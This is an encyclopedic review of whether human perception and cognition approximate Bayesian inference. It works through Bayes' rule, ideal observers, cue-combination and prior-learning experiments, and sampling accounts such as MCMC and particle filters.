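# Do humans approximate Bayesian inference? Sampling, variational and bounded accounts of the mind and brain

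## Bayesian inference and why it is hard to do exactly

Bayesian inference is a method for revising beliefs given new evidence. It multiplies how probable each possibility seemed beforehand by how probable the new observation would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Many psychologists and neuroscientists think that human perception and thought work roughly this way. A half-heard sentence or a shape in a dark room has several possible explanations, and people usually settle on a sensible one in a fraction of a second. But exact Bayesian calculation is feasible only for small or specially structured problems, and people also make systematic errors. Most defenders therefore make the weaker claim that the brain approximates Bayesian inference. They disagree about how it does so, and sceptics doubt that it does.

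The idea goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician who treated probability as a degree of belief, and Hermann von Helmholtz, the German physiologist who in the 1860s described seeing as an unconscious inference from an ambiguous image to its likely cause. In the 1960s psychologists began checking people's stated probabilities against Bayes' rule, and found that people revised their beliefs in the right direction but too little. In 1972 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported a more serious error: people could focus on the evidence presented to them and neglect how common each possibility was beforehand. The approach regained support from the late 1980s, when researchers turned from explicit probability judgements to memory and categorisation. Knill and Pouget (2004), in *The Bayesian brain*, then stated the hypothesis that the brain represents sensory information as probability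 distributions, but acknowledged that there were hardly any neural data on the question. *An Information-Theoretic Framework For Optimizing Experimental Design To Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes* (2026) still describes the neural question as actively debated.

### Bayes' rule

Suppose an experimenter has two urns. Urn A holds 80 green marbles and 20 yellow ones, and urn B holds 40 green and 60 yellow. The experimenter picks urn A with probability 0.4 or urn B with probability 0.6, draws a marble from that urn out of sight, and holds it up. The marble is green. Which urn did it come from?

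The probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 are the *prior*, the belief before the evidence. The *likelihood* is how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis: 0.8 for urn A and 0.4 for urn B. (These two numbers need not add up to one, because they are probabilities of the marble's colour and not of the urn.) Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.32 for A and 0.24 for B. The two products sum to 0.56, and dividing each by that sum gives the *posterior*, the belief after combining prior and likelihood: about 0.57 for A and 0.43 for B. One green marble has made the less probable urn the more probable one. For any hypothesis h and data d, the same steps read:

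P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′)

where the vertical bar means "given" and the sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis h′ under consideration.

Perception differs from the urn game in that no experimenter discloses everything the observer needs, so the observer has to bring a *generative model*, a set of assumptions about how hidden causes produce what the senses receive. These hidden causes are *latent variables*, which the observer has to infer because the senses register only their effects.

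### Sight and touch

Suppose a person looks at a small block while holding it. Sight gives a width of 50 mm, with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and touch gives 55 mm, with a standard deviation of 2 mm. If the two errors are independent and follow bell-shaped Gaussian distributions, and all widths were equally probable beforehand, Bayes' rule reduces to a weighted average of the two estimates. Each estimate is weighted in proportion to its reliability, which is one divided by its variance (the square of the standard deviation).

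Sight has a reliability of 1/1² = 1 and touch of 1/2² = 0.25. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the combined estimate is

0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 55 = 51 mm.

Reliabilities add, so the combined estimate has a variance of 1/1.25 = 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.89 mm. This is more precise than sight alone, even though touch is much less reliable here. A plain average of the two would give 52.5 mm with a standard deviation of about 1.12 mm, so a person who weighted the senses equally would do worse than one who used sight alone.

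A prior enters the sum just as a third sense would. If the person knows that blocks of this kind average 45 mm with a standard deviation of 2 mm, the prior has a reliability of 0.25. The estimate then moves from 51 to 50 mm, and its standard deviation falls to about 0.82 mm.

### The ideal observer

To choose an action, an observer needs both a posterior and a *loss function*, which measures how bad each action would be in each possible state of the world. Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel (2021), in *Representations of uncertainty*, describe the standard method in terms of utility, which is loss with the sign reversed. The observer averages the utility of each available action over the posterior, then takes the action with the highest average.

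The loss function can change the answer a good deal, even when the belief about the block stays the same. With the flat prior, the estimate of the block's width was 51 mm. If the person must now open finger and thumb to grasp the block, and each millimetre too narrow is nine times as bad as each millimetre too wide, the best opening is about 52.1 mm, the width that the block has a 90 per cent chance of not exceeding.

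An *ideal observer* is a model that makes the best possible use of noisy evidence and prior knowledge for a given task and goal. Researchers use it as a standard for judging human performance. Even an ideal observer makes errors, and the one in the block example misses the true width by more than 0.89 mm about a third of the time. It is also ideal only relative to a generative model and a loss function, which makes it hard to compare with people. Samuel Gershman explains in *The Bayesian brain*, a chapter of his textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, that researchers cannot find out whether behaviour is Bayesian without knowing which prior, likelihood and utility function the brain uses, if it uses any. For example, if someone opens finger and thumb to 52 mm, that single response cannot show whether they are a near-perfect observer who dislikes knocking things over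 or a mediocre one who gives touch too much weight.

### Marginalisation and its cost

With two urns, the denominator of Bayes' rule is a sum of two terms. Ordinary scenes contain many unknowns that interact. Koblinger and colleagues use the example of a commuter looking for a bicycle at the station at the end of the day. Only one latent variable matters to the commuter, the bicycle's location. The image on the retina, though, also depends on the make and colour of all the other bicycles, on the lighting and on the angle of view. To find the probability of one location, the commuter would have to add up the probabilities of every combination of those other things that could go with it:

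P(location | image) = Σ P(location, everything else | image)

with the sum running over all the possible values of "everything else". This is *marginalisation*, summing (or, for continuous quantities, integrating) over every value of the variables that do not matter to the question asked.

Each additional yes-or-no unknown doubles the number of combinations, so 10 unknowns have 1,024 joint states and 30 have 1,073,741,824. A computer that handles a billion states a second would get through all the states of 30 unknowns in about a second, but it would need more than 36 years for 60 unknowns.

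*Approximate inference*, another chapter of Gershman's textbook, uses the example of a person feeling for the light switch at night. The visual system has to work out the orientation of the edge at each point in an image full of dim contours. With M possible orientations and N locations, there are M to the power N possible arrangements. Eight orientations at a hundred locations, a coarse grid compared with the eye's, already give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Treating each location separately would reduce the task to a hundred small choices, but it would ignore the tendency of neighbouring edges to line up, which makes a contour stand out from clutter.

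For any one arrangement of edges, the numerator of Bayes' rule is easy to compute, since it is the prior times the likelihood. It is also easy to tell which of two arrangements is more probable, because the denominator cancels when one posterior is divided by the other. But the denominator is intractable, and so is the actual probability of either arrangement. Choosing an action takes still more computation, because the expected utility of each action is itself a sum over states. Koblinger and colleagues describe the computation for both steps as prohibitive in the general case.

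This problem arises even with simple laboratory stimuli. Rahnev (2019), in *The Bayesian brain: What is it and do humans have it?*, considers the brain's response to a tilted bar, which depends not only on the tilt but also on the bar's colour and size, the background, the illumination, and the observer's attention, arousal and metabolic state. To recover the tilt alone, a strictly Bayesian brain would have to integrate over all the other factors, and Rahnev argues that for many forms of neural response no real brain could do this.

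Exact inference is still easy for some large problems. If the unknowns are jointly Gaussian and the observations are weighted sums of them plus Gaussian noise, the posterior is also Gaussian, and its means, variances and covariances describe it completely. For 30 unknowns, that is 495 numbers, which standard matrix methods can compute in tens of thousands of arithmetic steps. Independent unknowns are easier still, since each can be inferred separately. Unknowns arranged in a chain, where each depends directly only on its neighbours, are also easy because the sum can be computed link by link, and the number of steps grows only in proportion to the chain's length. Inference about edges in a two-dimensional image is harder, because each edge influences the others along many routes at once.

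The block problem is an easy one, as are many of the tasks in which experiments have found people close to optimal. This is partly by design, because an experimenter who wants to compare people with an ideal observer must first be able to compute what the ideal observer would do. Success in such a task shows that people can do something equivalent to taking a weighted average, but not how they cope with a hundred interacting unknowns. The natural suggestion is that they approximate, although formal proofs show that approximate inference can be intractable too.

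### Three claims that often run together

People who argue about whether the brain "is Bayesian" are often arguing about different things. It helps to separate three levels at which, as the vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982, one can explain an information-processing system. The goal, which Marr called the "computational" level, is the problem the system solves and what would count as a correct answer. The algorithm is the representations and steps the system uses to get there. The implementation is how the system physically carries out those steps. For the block, the goal is the most accurate possible estimate of width, and reliability weighting is the correct answer. Several algorithms would reach it. A person might work out both variances and compute the weighted average, or draw random guesses from the posterior and average those, or have learned from long practice to trust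 the eyes four times as much as the hands in good light. How neurons carry out any of these is a question of implementation.

The claim that *behaviour is close to optimal* concerns the goal of the computation. Researchers test it by comparing people's responses with those of an ideal observer, but a good match does not show how people produce their responses. Koblinger and colleagues point out that the optimal action is a function of the observations. A system could therefore learn to map observations directly to actions without computing a posterior.

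The claim that *the mind computes with probabilities* is about the algorithm. It requires something inside the person to serve as the prior and likelihood, and a process that combines them. Flexibility would be one sign of this. If the penalty for a narrow grip disappeared, a person with a posterior over the block's width could keep the posterior and change only the loss function, whereas a person relying on a habit would have to learn a new one. Computing with probabilities does not guarantee good performance, because someone can apply Bayes' rule correctly to a mistaken generative model and be wrong nearly every time.

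Knill and Pouget's hypothesis that *neurons represent distributions* concerns the implementation, and it also has weaker and stronger versions. A brain might track its uncertainty only about the variable that matters for the decision at hand, such as the bicycle's location. In the stronger version, it tracks uncertainty about many variables at once and all along the perceptual pathway, including the colours and shapes of the other bicycles. Koblinger and colleagues judged in 2021 that behavioural experiments had not yet provided enough evidence for the stronger version.

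Rahnev draws the line in a slightly different place, between an "as if" view, in which the brain only behaves as though it used Bayes' theorem, and a "realist" view, in which it literally contains a generative model and a prior and performs the computation. Rahnev complains that most authors do not commit to either. Rahnev would reserve the phrase "Bayesian brain" for the realist view and finds no direct evidence for that view. This is a fair complaint about the phrase, but it does not apply to researchers who claim only that behaviour is near-optimal, which is not a claim about brains.

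### Four positions

On the sampling account, the brain replaces the full posterior with a limited number of random draws from it and uses a possibility's share of the draws as an estimate of its probability. On the variational account, the brain selects the distribution closest to the posterior from a family of simple distributions. In the neuroscientist Karl Friston's version, as presented in *Extended predictive coding framework as variational free-energy minimisation under exponential-family assumption* (2026), it does this by adjusting the distribution's parameters to minimise a quantity called variational free energy. The bounded, or resource-rational, account treats human inference as the best available balance between accuracy and the amount of computation. These accounts can overlap, since a theorist may hold that the brain draws samples and also that the computation they require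 determines how many it draws. Sceptics reply that people follow simpler rules or that the approximation claim is too flexible to test. Some, including Mangalam (2025) in *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, argue that even approximate Bayesian inference would need more energy than the brain appears able to spare.

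## The case that people come close to the Bayesian ideal

In many experiments, people take account of their uncertainty and weigh evidence nearly as an ideal observer would. But exact inference is infeasible for most problems outside the laboratory. Defenders of approximate inference usually conclude that the brain must use an approximation, which works well on simple tasks and fails systematically on hard ones.

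### The argument from limited resources

The claim that exact inference requires too much computation is the less controversial one. Besides the exponential growth in the number of combinations, *How the brain might work* (2017) describes a shortage of data, since even a lifetime of experience provides too little to determine a complete statistical model of the world. A brain would therefore have to simplify its generative model as well as its calculations.

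The claim about behaviour matters more, because if people ignored uncertainty, the difficulty of computing exact inference would be no reason to think they approximate it. In *How does the brain compute with probabilities?*, Haefner, Savin and colleagues (2024) see ample behavioural evidence that perceptual and motor decisions respond to changing uncertainty roughly as probabilistic inference requires. They infer that the brain represents uncertainty, though perhaps not whole distributions. They leave open whether human inference is close enough to optimal for Bayesian theory to be a useful framework.

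However, the evidence that people come close to the ideal is mostly from tasks that are easy to solve exactly. To extend it to hard problems, a defender has to assume that the brain handles easy and hard problems in much the same way. This is plausible, since people look at a tilted bar in a laboratory and at a crowded street with the same visual system. But Haefner and colleagues acknowledge that the brain may have learned different methods for different tasks. Even if the assumption is right, we can't infer from it which approximation the brain uses.

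### Seeing and feeling a ridge

In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested whether people weight sight and touch according to how reliable each sense is. Four observers judged the height of a virtual ridge, about 55 mm tall, that they saw in a stereoscopic display, felt between finger and thumb, or both saw and felt.

Ernst and Banks first measured a threshold for each sense alone, the difference in height at which observers correctly picked the taller ridge 84 per cent of the time. For touch it was about 8.5 per cent of the ridge's height. For sight it ranged from 4 per cent with a clear display to 20 per cent with the noisiest, in which the experimenters had scattered the dots in depth. Reliability is inversely proportional to the square of the threshold, so an ideal observer combining the two senses should give sight a weight of about 0.82 with the clear display and 0.15 with the noisiest.

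To measure the weights people actually used, Ernst and Banks made a ridge's seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm and found which ordinary ridge seemed equally tall. If a ridge looked 58 mm tall and felt 52 mm tall, the ideal observer would match it to an ordinary ridge of about 56.9 mm when the display was clear and 52.9 mm when it was noisiest. The observers' matches shifted from the seen towards the felt height much as predicted as the noise increased, and none of them noticed the conflict.

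Someone who always trusted their eyes would have chosen 58 mm whatever the noise, and someone who always split the difference would have chosen 55 mm. A third strategy, relying on whichever sense is better at the moment, is harder to rule out from the matches because it would also favour sight in clear displays and touch in noisy ones. But someone using it could never do better with two senses than with the better one alone. Combining the senses should lower the threshold, most of all when they are equally reliable, in which case two thresholds of 8.5 per cent would become one of about 6 per cent. The thresholds measured with both senses were close to these predictions. The observers received no feedback, and the noise changed at random from trial to trial, so they could not have learned the right weights by trial and error during the experiment.

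### Learning a prior

Ernst and Banks assumed a flat prior. In *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning* (2004), Körding and Wolpert tested whether people could learn a new prior and use it. Ten people reached for a target with a finger they could not see, while a computer displaced the cursor that represented it. The displacement was random, with an average of 1 cm to the right and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Halfway through the reach, the cursor either appeared for a tenth of a second, as a sharp dot, a small cloud of dots or a larger cloud, or did not appear at all. People saw where the cursor finished only on trials with the sharp dot.

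After 1,000 practice trials, people had learned the average shift. When they got no glimpse of the cursor, they pointed on average 0.97 cm to the left of the target, which almost exactly cancelled it. The harder question is what they did when the glimpse disagreed with the average shift, for example when the true shift was 2 cm.

Someone who trusted the glimpse completely would correct by 2 cm on average, however blurred it was. Someone who had learned a fixed rule for turning seen positions into corrections could do as well as a Bayesian on the sharp trials, but would have to apply the same rule to the blurred ones, because only the sharp trials revealed the final error. A Bayesian observer would rely more on the 1 cm average as the blur increased. For the visual uncertainties Körding and Wolpert estimated (0.36, 0.67 and 0.8 cm), the Bayesian corrections are about 1.66, 1.36 and 1.28 cm.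 People's corrections shrank as the blur increased, which counts against the other two strategies.

The exact sizes are weaker evidence. Ernst and Banks had measured each sense separately, but Körding and Wolpert had to infer visual uncertainty from the same pointing errors they wanted to explain, so they described the match as qualitative.

They also trained six new people on shifts that fell into two clusters, 4 cm apart. With two clusters, the best correction follows a curve instead of a straight line, and so did the responses. A fitted Bayesian model put the clusters 4.8 cm apart. But this time people saw their final error on every trial and the blur never varied, so a learned rule could have produced the same curve. Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014) also note, in *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, that training on two-cluster priors takes much longer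 and that performance appears suboptimal.

### Illusions that an ideal observer would share

A Bayesian observer with a sensible prior will sometimes be wrong, and Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002) argued in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts* that many motion illusions are errors of this kind. They start from the fact that a small patch of a moving edge reveals only the motion at right angles to the edge, so the visual system has to combine information from several edges to work out where an object is going.

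When a thin, slanted rhombus moves horizontally, people see it move horizontally at high contrast, but at low contrast it seems to drift diagonally. A fat rhombus seems to move horizontally at both contrasts. Averaging the motions of the edges would give diagonal motion, while finding the one motion compatible with all the edges, or tracking the corners, would give horizontal motion. None of these rules fits all the cases. A theorist could add another rule for choosing among them, but with enough such additions almost any result would fit.

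Weiss and colleagues replaced the rules with an ideal observer that makes two assumptions: that measurements are noisy, and that slow motion is more probable than fast. For a simple striped pattern, the most probable speed is

estimated speed = true speed × S / (S + R)

where S is the strength of the signal in the image, which grows with the square of contrast, and R is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the prior. If S is four times R, the estimate is 80 per cent of the true speed. Halving the contrast makes S equal to R, and the estimate drops to 50 per cent. People also see low-contrast patterns as slower, which may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog.

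The same assumptions explain how the rhombus appears to move. The edges of a thin rhombus are nearly parallel, so at low contrast many different motions fit them almost equally well, and the prior favours the slower, diagonal one. The edges of a fat rhombus differ enough in direction to determine which motion is seen.

Weiss and colleagues adjusted R by hand for each experiment, but it was the model's only free parameter and could not fit every possible result. No value of R makes the model predict that people see the motion of thin rhombuses more accurately than that of fat ones, or the motion of faint rhombuses more accurately than that of bright ones. When the team showed three people a series of faint rhombuses from thin to fat, the perceived direction changed gradually from diagonal towards horizontal, as the model predicted. The model also reproduced a range of effects published by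 other laboratories, but it did not exactly match how perceived speed depends on contrast. A better fit required an extra stage to convert physical contrast into perceived contrast.

The main weakness is the prior, which Weiss and colleagues assumed without direct evidence. In *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception* (2006), Stocker and Simoncelli instead inferred each person's prior and noise from speed judgements. The fitted model described every subject's data accurately, but a good fit does not prove that people expect slow motion. Contrast and speed are related in natural images, and someone who had learned that relation might misjudge faint patterns in the same way. These illusions also do not show that the brain's calculations are approximate, because an observer who made the same assumptions and calculated exactly would see them too.

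### Moving a category boundary

In cue combination, uncertainty determines how much weight each piece of evidence should get. In some tasks, it also changes the decision rule. In *Trial-to-trial, uncertainty-based adjustment of decision boundaries in visual categorization*, Qamar, Cotton and colleagues (2013) asked humans and monkeys to sort tilted stimuli into two categories with the same average tilt. Tilts varied only a little in one category and widely in the other. The sensible rule is to choose the narrow category when the tilt seems close to the average, but how close it must be depends on how clearly the observer can see the stimulus.

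Suppose the categories are equally common and have standard deviations of 3° and 12°. If the observer's measurement error has a standard deviation of 1°, the best boundary is about 5.4° either side of the average. If that rises to 10°, the boundary should move out to about 12.6°, because even a stimulus from the narrow category will often look quite tilted.

An observer with a fixed boundary would also make more mistakes as visibility fell, so a drop in accuracy is weak evidence that observers move the boundary. How often they choose each category is better evidence. For a stimulus exactly at the average tilt, with a measurement error of 10°, an observer who kept the boundary at 5.4° would choose the narrow category 41 per cent of the time, while one who moved it to 12.6° would choose it 79 per cent of the time. Qamar and colleagues found that humans and monkeys moved their boundaries from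 trial to trial as the noise level changed, and that some performed close to optimally.

### Deciding whether two signals belong together

The conflicts in Ernst and Banks's experiment were small enough for people to treat sight and touch as two measurements of the same ridge. When signals differ more, an observer should also consider whether they have the same source. A passenger in a stationary train faces this problem when the train alongside pulls out. The view suggests movement, but the balance organs of the inner ear register none. *Bayesian causal inference* is the proposal that people estimate the probability of a common source and combine the signals accordingly. Shams and Beierholm (2022) present it as a unifying theory for neuroscience.

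The calculation uses Bayes' rule to compare the hypotheses that two signals have one source or two. Suppose that vision measures a person's direction of travel with a standard deviation of 2° and the vestibular system measures it with a standard deviation of 4°. Directions vary around straight ahead with a standard deviation of 20°, and the two hypotheses are equally probable beforehand. The vestibular signal indicates straight ahead, and the visual signal indicates a direction to the right. If the signals differ by 5°, the probability of a common source is about 0.71. It falls to 0.28 at 10° and almost zero at 20°. A mismatch is weaker evidence for two sources when the signals are less reliable. If both measurement errors are doubled, the probability of a common source at 10° is 0.57.

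Suppose the person has to report which way their body is moving. They could average the combined estimate and the vestibular estimate, weighting each by the probability of its hypothesis. The visual signal would then pull the answer by about 2.8° when the conflict is 5°, by 2.2° when it is 10°, and hardly at all when it is 20°. For an observer who always fused the signals, the pull would grow with the conflict, from 4° to 8° to 16°.

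Sun, Chen and Zeng (2026), in *Decoding self-motion*, reviewed experiments in which a platform moves people while a screen displays a separate pattern of motion. They found strong evidence that people combine the signals flexibly, but thought much of it could not show whether people perform causal inference, which here means judging whether the signals share a source. An observer who simply assumed a common source would also weight the signals by their reliability, so finding such weighting is not enough. *The Neural Mechanisms of Visual and Vestibular Interaction in Self-Motion Perception*, for example, describes an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which macaques judged direction more precisely with both signals than with either alone, as optimal integration predicts. The result supports near-optimal combination but does not show whether the monkeys considered that the signals might have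 separate sources.

A gradual decline in visual influence as the conflict grows is also ambiguous, because it could come from a rule that discounts discrepant signals or from a sharp threshold blurred by noise. Sun and colleagues give more weight to experiments that change the apparent source of the visual motion. Dokka and colleagues (2019) did this by adding moving objects to the scene, and found that sight had less influence on perceived direction when the objects' own movement could plausibly explain what people saw. A rule that responded only to the size of the conflict would not produce that effect.

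In another design, people report which direction they are moving and also say whether the signals belong together. Acerbi and colleagues (2018) combined the two sets of answers and found stronger evidence against compulsory fusion. But a simple rule with a fixed cut-off for separating the signals explained the combined answers at least as well as a fully Bayesian rule. The best-fitting strategy also differed between individuals.

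Some recent results don't fit the reliability prediction. In *Augmentation of self-motion perception with synthetic auditory cues* (2026), people learned to use an artificial sound as a cue to their own movement and performed better with it than with the vestibular signal alone, but they gave the vestibular signal more weight than its reliability justified. The paper attributes this to inferred relevance, meaning that people may trust a new sound less because they are less sure that it tells them about their movement. This explanation is compatible with causal inference but doesn't follow from the reliability formula alone.

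### Why good answers do not reveal the method

Even if people's judgments in the ridge experiment matched the ideal observer perfectly, the brain could have produced them in several ways. Ernst and Banks suggested one that doesn't involve calculating a variance or a weight. One group of neurons responds to sight and another to touch, and each neuron responds most to a preferred height. A clear signal produces a narrow peak of activity across a group, and a noisy signal produces a broad one. Multiplying the two patterns point by point gives a new peak that lies closer to the narrower one. The result resembles a reliability-weighted average because the width of each peak already reflects the uncertainty of its signal.

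Using bell-shaped distributions makes the methods still harder to tell apart, because the mean, median and most probable value of a Gaussian posterior are all the same. A person who works with the whole distribution will therefore give the same estimate as one who keeps only the most probable value. Rahnev goes further in *Case against full probability distributions*, arguing that no experiment has yet provided evidence that people use the whole distribution when they decide.

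Researchers can separate these possibilities by asking people for information that the simpler method would have discarded. *Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) does this with displays of several colours. To name the most common colour, people need to remember only that one. On some trials, however, that colour is not an option, and they must choose the more frequent of two others. Anyone who had remembered only the most common colour would have to guess.

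Egger and Jazayeri (2018), in *A nonlinear updating algorithm captures suboptimal inference*, instead made the calculation harder. They asked people to reproduce a time interval after measuring it once or twice. Because timing errors grow with the length of the interval, simple algorithms that suffice in easier tasks can't combine the two measurements optimally. People used the second measurement to improve their estimates, but they fell short of the Bayesian optimum.

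## Sampling: beliefs as a few random draws

Suppose the commuter looking for their bicycle could imagine complete pictures of the station. Each picture would specify the lighting and the position and colour of every bicycle, and would come to mind with a frequency proportional to its posterior probability. If their bicycle stood by the north entrance in 14 of 20 pictures, the commuter could estimate the probability of that location as about 0.7. They could ignore the other bicycles and the lighting instead of summing over all the possibilities for them.

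This is *sampling*, which statisticians and computer scientists have long used, in the form of *Monte Carlo* methods, on problems too large to calculate exactly. The main advocates of sampling as a theory of the mind include Adam Sanborn, Nick Chater, Edward Vul, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum. They think it explains why people's answers can be close to the Bayesian ideal on average even though individual answers are erratic and often wrong.

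### From draws to probabilities

With K draws from the posterior, the estimate for any hypothesis h given data d is its share of the draws:

P(h | d) ≈ (number of draws in which h is true) / K

The same draws are enough to choose an action, because the observer can average each action's utility over them instead of over the whole posterior.

If the true probability is p and the K draws are independent, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/K). For a probability of 0.7, that is about 0.10 with 20 draws and 0.05 with 80. Halving the error always takes four times as many draws. The error does not depend directly on the number of unknowns, so a station with a thousand bicycles needs no more draws than one with ten, whereas the computation needed for exact marginalisation can double with every added yes-or-no unknown.

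The philosopher Icard points out in *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity* that drawing exact samples from a distribution is in general as hard as calculating it. Practical algorithms instead draw from an easier distribution and correct for the difference, or approach the posterior step by step.

### Three ways to get the draws

*Importance sampling* takes draws from a simple distribution and weights them to correct for the difference between it and the target distribution. In the urn problem, a person could imagine ten cases from the prior, four with urn A and six with urn B. After seeing a green marble, they would weight each case by its likelihood, 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. The weights total 3.2 for A and 2.4 for B, so A's share is 3.2/5.6, or 0.57, which is the exact posterior. Ten random draws would not usually split exactly four to six, so a real estimate would be a little off.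 The method fails when the simple distribution rarely produces the hypotheses that matter. If only one prior draw in a thousand is compatible with the evidence, ten draws will include no compatible case 99 per cent of the time.

*Types of approximation for probabilistic cognition* (Sanborn, 2015) connects importance sampling with exemplar models, established theories in which people judge a new item by its similarity to remembered ones. The remembered items serve as the samples, and their similarity to the new item determines their weights. When people reproduce something they have just seen, their responses drift towards items they saw earlier. A Bayesian observer would show some drift too, but the exact form of people's drift differs from the ideal in a way that a small number of samples can explain.

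*Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) requires less advance knowledge of where the probable hypotheses lie. It starts from a single hypothesis and repeatedly considers changing it. In the simplest version, the Metropolis algorithm, one step goes as follows:

1. From the current hypothesis h, propose another, h′, usually by making a small random change.
2. Compute the ratio r = P(d | h′) P(h′) / P(d | h) P(h).
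3. If r is 1 or more, move to h′. If it is less than 1, move with probability r and otherwise stay at h.
4. Record the resulting hypothesis as the next draw, even if it is the same as the last one.

This works because the denominator of Bayes' rule cancels from the ratio. The ratio needs a correction if proposals are more likely in one direction than the other. In the urn problem, prior times likelihood is 0.32 for A and 0.24 for B. From A, the ratio for a move to B is 0.24/0.32, so the chain moves three times in four. From B, the ratio for a move to A is above 1, so the chain always moves. In the long run, moves in the two directions must balance, so A's share times 0.75 equals B's share. A's share is therefore 1/1.75, or 0.57 again, and the method never requires computing the sum of 0.56.

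With two urns, the chain can reach any hypothesis in one step. But in the dark bedroom with a hundred edges, a step might rotate only one edge, so each draw closely resembles the one before. If neighbouring draws have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, 1,900 steps give about as much information as 100 independent draws. The early draws also depend on where the chain began.

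A *particle filter* is suited to evidence that arrives piece by piece. It keeps a set of hypotheses (the particles), reweights them after each new piece of evidence, and in more elaborate versions replaces the worst with copies of the better ones. In 2009 Levy, Reali and Griffiths applied this to sentences such as "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped." The sentence is grammatical if someone else brought the woman the sandwich, but most readers assume that she did the bringing and get stuck at the last word. Suppose the correct reading has a probability of 5 per cent just before "tripped". The chance that it is missing from a set of ten independent particles is about 60 per cent, and with a hundred particles it is less than 1 per cent. Once the correct reading is missing from the set, reweighting can't bring it back, and the reader has to start again.

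### One and done

In 2006 Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people to predict everyday quantities, such as the total baking time of a cake that has been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answers closely matched those of an ideal observer who knew how long cakes really take. But Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) point out in *One and Done?* that individual answers were spread roughly as widely as the posterior, rather than clustered around the best answer, as if each person had drawn one or a few baking times from it and reported the result.

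Goodman and colleagues had found a similar pattern in how people learn categories. The proportion of people who put a new item in a category almost exactly matched the Bayesian probability that it belonged there, which is an average over all the possible sorting rules. But each person's answers to seven test items seemed to follow only one or a few rules.

Vul and colleagues argue that people can rely on one or two draws, where statisticians typically use hundreds or thousands, because choosing well takes far less precision than estimating a probability. Suppose one of two options has a posterior probability of 0.7 of being correct. Always choosing that option gives 70 per cent accuracy. Someone who goes by a single draw chooses it only 70 per cent of the time, and so is right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of occasions. The majority of three draws favours the better option 78 per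 cent of the time, which raises accuracy to about 61 per cent.

Extra draws also take time that could be used for the next decision. The table assumes that each decision takes three seconds to carry out and each draw adds 0.3 seconds. The last two columns show averages over problems in which the better option's posterior probability is equally likely to take any value between 0.5 and 1.

| Draws per decision | Right when the posterior is 0.7 | Right on average | Right answers per hour |
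|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 50% | 600 |
| 1 | 58% | 67% | 727 |
| 3 | 61% | 70% | 646 |
| 5 | 63% | 71% | 571 |
| Full posterior | 70% | 75% | – |

One draw provides two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing, and it gives the most right answers per hour. Vul and colleagues reach the same conclusion under a range of assumptions, and it changes little if people can stop as soon as their draws agree. When there are more options, or when draws are very quick, the best number of draws goes up, in one case to 75. They consider it reasonable to assume that an action takes about ten times as long as a draw in most experiments, but admit that this is speculation.

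The argument depends on another decision always waiting. A person with only one choice to make and plenty of time gains nothing by hurrying. The argument also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Vul and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette, where a player who imagines a single outcome will overlook the bullet five times in six. They suggest that people might deliberately oversample outcomes with high stakes.

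If people weigh the effort of thinking against its benefits, they should take more draws when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues checked this against 25 published studies in which people repeatedly bet on one of two outcomes. They estimated the number of draws from how consistently people chose the more frequent outcome, and this estimate rose with the amount of money people could gain by choosing that outcome (a correlation of 0.61). The theory predicts this, but the correlation is across studies that differed in many other ways, and it would also appear if people were just more attentive when they could win more money.

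Vul and colleagues also don't claim that people always rely on a few draws. Their evidence comes mostly from judgements about what is likely to be true. They acknowledge that in sensory and motor tasks, such as judging the height of a ridge by sight and touch, people often seem much closer to the ideal.

### What a sampling mind should do

Any sampler that stops after a few draws will give variable answers. With one draw, a person should choose an option with a posterior of 0.7 about 70 per cent of the time, whereas an ideal observer with the same posterior would always choose it. People often choose roughly in proportion to the probabilities, which psychologists call *probability matching*. But Icard notes that the softmax rule, a standard formula for noisy choice, predicts the same proportions at one setting of its noise parameter. And if 70 per cent of a group choose the same option, each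 member might still be following their own fixed rule rather than sampling.

In 2008, Vul and Pashler asked people the same numerical questions twice. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and the benefit was larger when the guesses were three weeks apart than when they were made on the same day. If each person had held one fixed belief and reported it both times, averaging would not have helped.

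Under any sampler, errors should also shrink with time if people use the time for more draws. With independent draws, a tight deadline makes probability estimates more scattered but doesn't change their average. A *local* sampler such as MCMC reaches each hypothesis by making a small change to the last one, so a tight deadline also shifts the average because the chain has had less time to move away from its starting point.

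Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman applied this idea to a bias called the unpacking effect in *Where do hypotheses come from?* In an earlier study described in Gershman's *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, people put the probability of dying from a natural cause at 0.58 on average. When they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers totaled 0.73. On the sampling explanation, naming typical causes brings to mind probable cases that people might otherwise have missed, while naming unusual ones leaves the chain stuck among improbable cases and lowers the total. Dasgupta and colleagues produced both effects with the same method. They only partly confirmed the prediction that time pressure and a distracting second task would make the effects larger.

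Local samplers, unlike independent ones, depend on where they start. The standard example is anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed, then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. A chain that starts at the anchor and stops early would produce the same pattern. If a chain starts at 10, the posterior mean is 40, and each step closes on average a tenth of the remaining gap, the expected position is 29.5 after ten steps and 39.8 after fifty. Particle filters have a related weakness, because early evidence can eliminate hypotheses that later evidence would have favoured.

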